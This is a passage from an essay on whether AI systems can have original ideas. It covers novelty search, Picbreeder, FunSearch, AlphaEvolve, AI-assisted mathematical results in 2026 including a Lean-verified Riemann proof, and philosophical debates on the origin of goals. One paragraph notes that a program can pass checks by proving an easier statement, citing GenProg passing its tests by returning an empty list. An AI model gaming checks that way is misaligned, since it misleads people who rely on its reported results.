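Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze, and the program describes each robot by where it stops. Three earlier robots stopped at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and *k* is 2. Distance here is the square of the straight-line distance. A new robot that stops at (2, 2) is at a distance of 1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at (5, 4) is at distances of 18 and 20 from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 19. The program will breed from the robot at (5, 4) even if it has gone the wrong way.

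The archive makes this different from wandering at random. Once a few robots have stopped in a corner, stopping there again earns little reward. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, the program also began with small neural networks and gradually added connections, so it used up simple behaviours before reaching complicated ones.

They tested the method on a simulated robot with six sensors for walls and four for the direction of the goal. One version of the program rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, another for stopping somewhere new, and a third gave them random scores. All other settings were the same. The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, and to get out of them a robot had to go through areas that scored much worse.

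| Maze | Rewarded for novelty | Rewarded for closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not run |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than breeding at random. (The paper reports 3 successes in one passage and 4 in a later one, but the point holds either way.) When novelty search succeeded, it needed about 35,000 trials on average, out of a maximum of 250,000. Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded eventually, rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials as novelty search.

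Lehman and Stanley got a similar result with a simulated two-legged robot, where the goal was to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, and the best covered 13.7 metres. A program that rewarded distance averaged 2.88 metres, and its best robot covered 6.8 metres. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall as far forward as they can, and getting better at falling doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewarded each new way of falling until the easy ones ran out. A robot then had to stay upright to do anything new.

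This is strong evidence that a program can reach a goal more often when its score doesn't measure progress toward that goal. Lehman and Stanley cautioned that this doesn't mean novelty search is better in general. It doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an ordinary objective to refine it.

The phrase "abandoning objectives" is also a little misleading. Novelty search still has a criterion for scoring candidates, which is an objective in the wider sense, and it selects as strictly as any other evolutionary algorithm. The goal no longer guides the search, but someone still has to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop.

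### Choosing the measure of difference

The person who sets up novelty search also decides what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that reached a certain place, so they compared robots by where they stopped. If they had compared them by average speed, the program would presumably have collected fast robots and slow ones, and might never have solved the maze.

Lehman and Stanley deliberately tested a poor measure of novelty. They described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so two robots on opposite sides of the goal could look identical. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when it used the robots' actual positions. It still did better than rewarding closeness to the goal, but it lost most of its advantage because the measure left out differences that mattered.

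The measure doesn't have to be precise, though. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid and recorded only which square a robot stopped in. The program could find solutions even with only four squares. At the other extreme, they described each robot by 200 points along its route, and this did no significant harm. So the program needed sensible guidance from its designers about what kind of difference was relevant, but not much detail.

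The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search. With two of them removed, a robot could stop somewhere new by going a little further into the empty space outside, without exploring any more of the maze, so novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A real inventor's situation is more like the open maze than the closed one, because there are countless ways to make something different and most are pointless.

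Even in the closed maze, novelty search could go on forever, producing robots that stopped a tiny distance from where earlier ones stopped. Each would be new by the program's measure, but Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find them underwhelming. In Boden's terms, the program can measure novelty but not value.

Yannakakis and Liapis distinguish novelty, which is being unlike what came before, from surprise, which is being unlike what was expected. If every card in a game so far has been different, another different card is novel but hardly surprising, while a repeat is surprising but not novel. Their program uses earlier generations to predict where the search is heading, then compares candidates with that prediction and rewards those that depart from it. But someone still has to choose how to measure the departure, and an unexpected candidate can be as worthless as one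 that is merely different.

### The Picbreeder skull

Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website that Kenneth Stanley's team launched in 2007, relied on people to judge what was interesting. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents for the next set. Visitors could publish their results, and others could continue breeding from them.

A small neural network produced each image by calculating the colour of each point from its position, so changing the network changed the picture. Most such networks produce shapeless blobs, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that visitors found thousands of interesting images, including a butterfly and a skull. The site set no target, so if an egg happened to turn into something like a teapot, a visitor could pursue the teapot instead.

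The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, and at some point they gained a mouth and eyes. Budd and Scarfe quote Stanley's explanation that the people who chose the symmetrical shape "were not thinking about skulls". Those people kept the shape because they liked it, and later pictures inherited its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether the route had left any trace in the network. They took a network with the same structure as the skull's, set the strengths of its connections at random, and trained it to reproduce the finished picture. They used the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts those strengths to reduce the error. The trained network produced a practically identical skull.

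The two networks worked very differently inside. Because each one draws a single picture, the researchers could also display each artificial neuron's contribution as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate neurons handled the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry until the final layer, and had in effect learned the left and right halves as two unrelated patterns.

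Changing single connections showed why this might matter for new ideas. In the Picbreeder network, changing one connection opened and closed the mouth and changing another made the skull wink, so small changes produced other plausible skulls. In the trained network, changing a connection only smeared the picture. A designer could therefore use the Picbreeder network to find new faces, but not the trained one.

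Kumar and colleagues call the tidy kind of organisation "unified" and "factored", because the network stores each feature once and keeps it separate from the others. They call the untidy kind "fractured" and "entangled". *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the contrast in causal terms, arguing that two networks can match in everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene.

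The experiment clearly shows that identical results can hide different potential for further invention. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because Kumar and colleagues analysed only a few pictures in what they call a toy domain. They suspect that large language models have the same fault, and point out that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got it right. They can't tell whether GPT-4 had learned a single method of adding or had only seen more examples, and they leave open whether enough data would fix the fault.

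### Who has to be interested?

Budd and Scarfe take the skull to show that creative work in general depends on understanding how borrowed ideas developed, because only then can one extend them. A forger may copy the *Mona Lisa* perfectly and still be hopeless at painting a new portrait. They call work inspired if its maker understood the sources well enough to take them further, and derivative if not, however good it looks.

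Budd and Scarfe conclude that creativity doesn't require the maker to intend the result. In 1945 the engineer Percy Spencer was standing near part of a radar set when the chocolate bar in his pocket melted. He hadn't planned to cook anything, but he understood what had happened and went on to invent the microwave oven. Budd and Scarfe also conclude that too much control can prevent creativity, and they think conditions are best when many independent people each follow their own interests.

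That describes Picbreeder well, but the site is an awkward example to use in arguing that invention needs no desire. A skull could appear without anyone wanting one, but at every step a person had to prefer one picture to 14 others. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people picked symmetrical shapes early on because they find regularity beautiful, and perhaps because they sensed which pictures could lead to more interesting ones. If so, the visitors' taste played the same role as the sense of beauty in Poincaré's theory, even though they had no goal.

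The human visitors may have been responsible for the network's tidy structure. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley asked whether setting an objective in advance has a hidden drawback. They used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but gave it finished Picbreeder images as targets. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks were significantly more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the standard training method wasn't the only cause of untidy structure.

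But both that experiment and the one with the skull added a target and removed the people, so either change could explain the difference. Separating them would require breeding pictures with neither a target nor human visitors, for instance by letting a program choose whichever image most improved its ability to compress what it had seen. If the resulting networks were as tidy as the skull's, human interest would have been unnecessary. If they were disorganised, Picbreeder would be evidence that taste contributes something these measures leave out.

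## Have AI systems had ideas that were new?

Picbreeder changed its networks at random, and people chose among the results. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, a language model makes the changes and a scoring program chooses among the results, so nobody's taste affects the search once it is running.

### A language model joined to a scorer

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One problem they tried was the cap set problem, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are either all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. The problem is to find the size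 of the largest such collection for any number of features. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody had found a set-free collection of more than 496.

FunSearch doesn't look for the collection directly. It looks for a short program that builds one, which is the approach Ventura and Brown favour:

1. People write the scoring program and a fixed routine that goes through the cards in order of priority, adding each card that doesn't complete a set. They leave open only the function that gives each card its priority.
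2. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of this function from its store, favouring high scorers, and asks a language model to write the next version.
3. A computer runs the new version and throws it away if it crashes or takes too long. Otherwise the score is the number of cards in the finished collection.
4. The new version goes into the store with its score, and the process starts again. The store consists of several separate populations. From time to time FunSearch empties the worst of them and restarts them from the best programs in the others.

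This process found a collection of 512 cards that contains no set. This is easy to verify, because each pair of cards has exactly one card that would complete a set, and a computer can check all 130,816 pairs in moments.

The prompts contained very little information about the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the language model as a source of varied programs that mostly run and occasionally contain an interesting idea. The method could work even if the model was wrong nearly every time, because the scorer threw out the failures. The model still worked much better than random mutation, since a random change to a program's text usually breaks it.

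*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more powerful successor that can edit whole programs instead of one short function. The system's prompts can include a description of the problem and the results of earlier attempts. Its best-known result is about multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with as many rows as columns.

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works even when the entries are complex numbers.

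This small saving compounds when the method is applied to larger matrices. For a 16×16 matrix, treated as a 4×4 arrangement of 4×4 blocks, the count falls from 2,401 to 2,304. The count of 48 was not itself new, because Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that needs only 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. But his method relies on *a* × *b* being equal to *b* × *a*, which is not generally true for blocks, so it can't produce the same compounded saving.

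Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. People chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored the answers, but they did not know the better answers that AlphaEvolve found.

### Two counterexamples

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose the right spacing. Each point well inside the grid has 8 others a knight's move away, at a distance of √5 steps, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 makes these distances exactly one unit. Shrinking it by √65 instead gives each point well inside the grid 16 neighbours at that distance, because 65 is both 64 + 1 and 49 + 16.

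In bigger grids, a point can have still more neighbours at a single distance, but the number rises extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he thought the number of pairs must grow more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample. The construction has to keep beating some fixed power as the number of points grows, so a single drawing would not have been enough. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the construction and wrote it up. One was Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Will Sawin of Princeton then strengthened the result.

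Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts Gowers's observation that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He still thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. We would say much the same of a human mathematician who solved the problem using other people's theorems. Specialists had worked on the problem for 80 years, so it is very unlikely that the model found the answer in its training data.

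The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is older. It concerns polynomial formulas that move points around, such as those that send each point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much such formulas stretch or shrink the area around each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. We can also undo this move with polynomial formulas, by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). Keller asked whether polynomial formulas whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be undone by polynomial formulas.

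Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted on X on a Sunday night in July 2026 that the conjecture was false. He credited the counterexample to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, the model had found it that day. Neither newspaper names an independent checker, but anyone with the formulas can easily check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points end up in the same place, which makes the move impossible to undo.

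The unit distance construction required more work from people than the Jacobian counterexample did. The counterexample can be tested directly, as an antenna can. The construction needed an argument that it would keep working for ever larger numbers of points, and people had to follow that argument before they could trust the result.

### The October manuscripts

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Alpöge had been working on the same problem for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and they posted their own papers on the same day. OpenAI had begun its attempt a week earlier, amid rumours that Anthropic was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Such a rumour is useful to anyone deciding where to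 spend millions of dollars' worth of computing, even though it contains no mathematics.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Ravi Singh reports in Mint that they contain solutions to or progress on 372 families of open problems. Many mathematicians had posed these problems over many years. The French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 from his own area and said that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field.

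The most admired manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had long known that the important zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1. They had also shown that there is a gap between these zeros and the strip's right-hand edge, but the gap might shrink to nothing further up the strip. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that a gap of some fixed width continues all the way up. Ball (2026), in *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, reports that James Maynard of Oxford, an authority on the subject, called this the most important result in analytic number theory for a century.

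We should be more careful about the rest. OpenAI supplied computer-checkable proofs for many of the manuscripts but warned that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Ball adds that some of the proofs are probably correct but of little value. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London complained that the papers did not really explain their results, and one speaker compared the papers to the undigested notebooks of a genius.

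That complaint affects how we count new ideas. A manuscript may contain a method that would be useful elsewhere, but if nobody can extract it, people have learned only that a statement is true. Silver's glue was in a similar position while it sat in 3M's files.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on the line halfway across the strip. If he was right, the usual estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number is off by no more than roughly the square root of that number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for a million. There are 78,498 primes, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's method gives about 78,627, an error of 129, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

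On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof while working with Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov proved a similar statement in a part of mathematics where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In outline, this kind of argument limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. But a zero can count more than once, as 3 does in (*x* − 3)². If every solution counts five times, there can be at most 20 of them.

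The argument therefore gets its strength from repeated zeros, which mathematicians detect by differentiating the polynomial. The analogy with whole numbers fails at this step because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 7.

Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link imitates one repetition. They still had to decide how many links to use, and Claude suggested √X, where X is the number up to which primes are being counted. For primes up to a million, that would be a thousand links. Alpöge picked out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

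Alpöge said he had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided the work to the right setting for the full version. An argument in OpenAI's earlier results had struck him as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. So an AI system produced one of the ideas, a person at a rival company recognised what it resembled, and a different AI system helped to extend it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge's timeline runs for about six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November.

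Nobody but Alpöge can tell exactly how much of the idea was Claude's, because he hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has little mastery of the area the theta lifts belong to, which makes it less likely that Claude was only filling in the details of his plan. But his note, like Watson's memoir, is a participant's account written after a success, and he works for the company that sells Claude. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

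Claude had less guidance in an earlier attempt, when Anthropic asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced a new result about the zeros as a by-product. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work, and Claude helped another staff member write a version that Lean could check.

### What the checkers checked

Experts could not judge the proof from Alpöge's note. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

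Lean can confirm that a proof has no gaps, but someone still has to check that the statement being proved is the right one. A program could pass every check by proving something easier with a similar name, as GenProg passed its tests by returning an empty list. Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched that definition exactly.

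The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they guarded against bugs in Lean itself by using several checking programs, some written in other programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

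Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A few more checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but those already complete had found no errors. The verified result also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider classes that mathematicians hope to include.

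It would be very surprising if the proof now turned out to be wrong, but on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Understanding the proof is a separate task. Alpöge had Claude rewrite the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, but the result was more than 250,000 pages long and he considered it unfit to publish. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation. Datta reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. If that is right, more than 99 per cent of the original code was unnecessary, and the ideas may be much easier to find than its length suggested.

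Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a draft of more than 900 pages that attempts a different proof. He released it because of Alpöge's announcement and says it is far from ready. If he can repair it, a human will have proved the same theorem without AI at almost the same time. The other proof would still be original, just as Newton's calculus was original even though Leibniz also developed calculus.

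### Ideas that nobody can check at once

A famous open problem is an unusually good test of originality, because there is no existing proof to copy and a checker can verify a new one. For most ideas, we can't rule out copying or confirm correctness in this way, and the evidence that AI has produced new ones is weaker.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals on language technology from 49 researchers with proposals on the same set topics from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team put the proposals into a similar style and gave them to 79 expert reviewers, who did not know which were AI-written. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 for novelty and the AI proposals 5.64.

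A proposal can look original because its author hasn't noticed why it won't work. So in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had the ideas carried out. They randomly assigned proposals to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, on both novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures.

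An idea's novelty score presumably fell when someone carried it out because the reviewers could see more clearly what the proposal amounted to once it was a working method, whereas an impressive description can hide a familiar technique.

Some of the proposals may not have been new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that resembled any of 50 machine-written research documents. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement. Researchers who wrote the earlier papers helped to confirm the matches, while automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for finding them. Reviewers who are only asked to rate novelty could easily miss such borrowing, so blind ratings probably overstate how new the machine's ideas are.

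Models also repeat themselves. Si, Yang and Hashimoto had their system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that different models also give similar answers. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver.

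If a person says that time is a river, the thought may at least be psychologically new, like the girl's ravelled sleeve. When 25 models repeatedly produce the same metaphor, the more likely explanation is that they learned from the same text and that the same training made them favour the same safe answers. Ten models may therefore be hardly more inventive than one.

But this describes what models produce when someone simply asks them for an idea. FunSearch keeps several populations of programs separate, partly to stop the search from settling on one kind, and novelty search uses an archive to avoid rewarding repetition. A search built around a repetitive model can still reach unusual results if something outside the model can recognise them. That is easy for matrix multiplication, but nobody has a comparable scorer for metaphors, and the best one available for research proposals takes a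 hundred hours of an expert's time.

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The systems behind the theorems of 2026 are far better at mathematics, but we can't infer from this that their research proposals would hold up when carried out, since proving a given statement and proposing a promising project are different skills.

### Della Corte's Babylonian machine

In *All the math we will not see*, the mathematician Alessandro Della Corte (2026) doubts that we can learn much about the future of mathematics from AI's successes on existing problems. He imagines that the Babylonians of 600 BC had today's AI technology but could train it only on the mathematics known by then. He doubts that anyone would expect it to produce Archimedes' results on floating bodies, or to find the curve down which a ball rolls fastest. Few people would expect a machine trained on the mathematics of 1550 to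 come up with the abstract algebra and set theory of the twentieth century. Yet many now expect AI to replace human mathematicians altogether. He thinks this is a double standard, because we see how unpredictable mathematics was only when we look back.

His explanation is that mathematics has three ingredients: existing mathematics, stimuli from the outside world, and internal labour that we barely understand. Mapmaking, for instance, contributed to geometry, and gambling to probability. An AI system has vastly more existing mathematics to draw on than any person does, but almost no stimuli from the outside world. So even if its results are brilliant, it may be doing something very different from what people do.

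The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks. A machine trained only on Babylonian tablets might fail because it had too little text to learn from, even if it were capable of new ideas. A Babylonian mathematician would not have found the fastest curve either. Finding it took more than two thousand years and many people building on each other's work. The fair comparison is with many machines that could publish, read each other's work and run experiments for centuries, and we can be much less confident about what they would fail to produce.

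A weaker version of the argument could still be true. Perhaps machines that only read mathematics would develop it in fewer directions than people who also had to navigate ships and forecast the weather. *Artificial Hivemind* gives some support to this, though metaphors are very different from algebra. The 2026 results don't count against the weaker version, because they all concern questions that people had already made precise. Della Corte, who wrote before the Riemann proof, said that his view was compatible with AI producing results of the highest difficulty and quality.

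He also concedes that AI might one day propose meaningful new paradigms, but writes that its mathematics would then be its own and not a substitute for ours. This changes the question from whether machines can have new ideas to which ideas we would lose by relying on them. Someone could share his worry about that loss and still think the Babylonian machine would have surprised us.

### Exploring, combining and transforming

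Boden's three kinds of novelty help to separate what these results support from what remains open.

| Result | Kind of novelty it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's cap set | Exploration | The rules already allowed the larger collection |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Exploration | It is a better procedure within ordinary algebra |
| Unit distance counterexample | Combination and exploration | The model applied existing mathematics to an old question in geometry |
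| Jacobian counterexample | Exploration | The formulas fit Keller's conditions, but nobody had found them |
| October manuscripts | Mostly exploration, as far as anyone can tell | They settle or advance existing problems, and few people have digested them |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Combination, possibly transformation | It joins Stepanov's method to theta lifts |
| Machine-written research proposals | Combination at best | Some borrow heavily, and their ratings fell once experts carried them out |

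The mathematical results easily meet the standard of being historically new, valuable and not copied. They are also surprising, though not always because of what they prove. Almost every mathematician already believed the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't expect a proof so soon. Mowshowitz notes that just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were predicting a proof around 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

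Each counterexample overturned something that many experts believed, so it may resemble a transformation. Kekulé's benzene ring overturned a belief too, but it also started a new branch of chemistry. A counterexample ends one line of research, and only later work can show whether it starts another. If Sawin and others turn the unit distance construction into a general method, historians might reasonably call it a transformation.

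In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates wonders whether the Riemann proof is the "Move 37" of mathematics. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and human experts at first took it for a mistake. Hassabis ranks an unprecedented move below inventing the game, so even this comparison doesn't put the proof in his highest category.

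Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician, would ask for more than solved problems. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes a "checklist" model of progress, in which mathematicians work through a list of major problems, from a "generative encounter" model, in which mathematics is open-ended and develops along with human purposes and experience. AI systems had an extraordinary 2026 by the first measure, but it is too early to judge them by the second. It is also too early to complain that AI has posed no question as good as Riemann's, because a problem takes years to acquire that kind of prestige, as Häggström (2026) points out in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*.

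Tao gave a more specific test in March, eight months before the proof appeared. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports him saying that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. In Boden's terms, a new type of mathematics would be transformation and a new connection would be combination. Alpöge's description fits combination better, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts both already existed. But a chain whose length grows with the numbers it is used to study might turn out to be a general substitute for differentiating whole numbers. If so, mathematicians could carry over arguments that had never worked for whole numbers, and the chain would be a good candidate for a new type of mathematics.

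## Where do the goals and standards come from?

Mathematicians posed the famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026, in some cases more than a century earlier. NASA's engineers likewise defined what counted as a good antenna for the antenna program. So a critic can accept that machines produce new and valuable results, and still object that the wants behind an optimisation procedure come from whoever wrote its objective.

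### What Lovelace denied

Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything is the oldest version of this objection. Her next sentence was "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She accepted that the machine could produce answers nobody had. In the same notes, she pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out, and she hoped it would settle disputed figures in astronomy. Different astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the Moon's motion.

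Lovelace placed the originality in the order given to the machine. Giving that order requires someone to know what they want and how to get it. The antenna program removed the second requirement. NASA's engineers still had to decide what they wanted from an antenna, but they could not have ordered that particular crooked wire, because they didn't know it would work.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work wasn't just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He thought a better objection was that machines never take us by surprise, but he said they often surprised him, mainly because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

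Being surprised by a machine is weak evidence of its originality, since people can also be surprised because they were careless. But Turing also argued that people expect no surprises from machines because they wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The antenna program's scoring function had, in a sense, already settled which shapes were good, but writing it did not tell the engineers what any of those shapes were.

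Turing also compared a machine given an idea to a struck piano string, which sounds briefly and then goes quiet. He thought a few human minds are more like a pile of nuclear fuel above a critical size, where one neutron sets off a growing reaction. In these minds, one idea leads to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, and suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through reward signals, which would make recent behaviour more likely to recur, and punishment signals, which would make it less likely. He noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

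Developers now train language models in much this way. But a teacher has to decide what to reward, so a critic can say that the pupil's wants still come from the teacher.

### Asking a program why

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, imagine questioning a creative program that can discuss its work freely but must tell the truth. Their example is The Painting Fool, a program that Colton developed to paint portraits. If we asked why it had painted someone in gloomy colours, it could reply that it had read a newspaper article and used it to simulate a mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted its pictures to have an interesting story behind them so that the program would appear more creative.

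Any truthful account of where a program's goals and standards come from therefore leads back to its designer. In later work, Colton and a colleague let a program generate its own colour preferences. This adds a step before the explanation reaches the designer, but it doesn't explain why the program should have preferences at all.

A curiosity reward has the same problem. In the Curious Whispers project, small robots listened to each other's tunes and sought out those that were neither too familiar nor too strange. If they heard nothing interesting, they made up their own. Nobody told them which tunes to like, but Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why a robot should be curious at all rather than, say, hide in a dark room. The only answer is that its designers wanted it to be curious.

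Guckelsberger and colleagues' remedy is to base a system's goals on its own upkeep, as in living things. Unlike a stone, an animal has to keep finding food and repairing itself to go on existing. They adopt two conditions from earlier work by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. The system must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, as a cell does when it builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It must also detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them.

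A system that acts to keep itself in existence would have to be somewhat inventive, because no fixed set of responses could cover every danger. A new response that kept it going would be valuable to the system itself, whether or not anyone else cared. We could ultimately explain its actions in terms of its own continued existence, without mentioning a designer.

Guckelsberger and colleagues admit that the two conditions may not be enough for a system to have intentions of its own, and that a large gap separates staying alive from painting portraits. An obvious objection is that an engineer who deliberately builds a self-maintaining robot chooses its goal, just as Colton chose The Painting Fool's. They could answer that the robot would still need energy and repairs even if the engineer lost interest. That seems a good answer, but it depends on what the goal does for the robot now, so they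 would have to give up the idea that a goal must have the right origin.

The proposal also separates having one's own goals from being good at inventing. Bacteria would meet both conditions and the antenna program meets neither, but only the program can design antennas. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that people may reasonably use other notions of creativity, including some that ignore the maker's own goals. Their argument is therefore more about whose achievement a design is than whether a machine can produce one.

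### Calculating with an "ought"

Herbert Simon gave a reason to think that getting from a goal to a design requires no desire. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he contrasted natural science, which studies how things are, with design, which is concerned with how things ought to be. Facts alone don't tell us how things ought to be, but Simon thought design could rely on ordinary optimisation rather than a special kind of reasoning.

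UC San Diego lecture slides on the book list the first parts of his scheme as "command variables", which are the means the designer controls, and "fixed parameters", which are the facts and laws the designer has to accept. The "ought" comes in through constraints, which any acceptable design must satisfy, and an objective, which ranks the designs that satisfy them.

Simon used the problem of choosing a diet, and a small version with made-up figures shows how this works. Suppose a canteen has to give each person at least 2,000 kilocalories and 60 grams of protein a day, as cheaply as possible, from bread and beans. A portion of either contains 500 kilocalories. A portion of bread costs £1 and contains 10 grams of protein, while a portion of beans costs £2 and contains 30 grams. If *x* is the number of portions of bread and *y* the number of portions of beans, the problem is to

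minimise *x* + 2*y*, where 500*x* + 500*y* ≥ 2,000 and 10*x* + 30*y* ≥ 60

Everyone needs at least four portions. Four portions of bread would cost £4 but contain only 40 grams of protein. Replacing one of them with beans adds the missing 20 grams for another £1, so the best diet is three portions of bread and one of beans, at £5.

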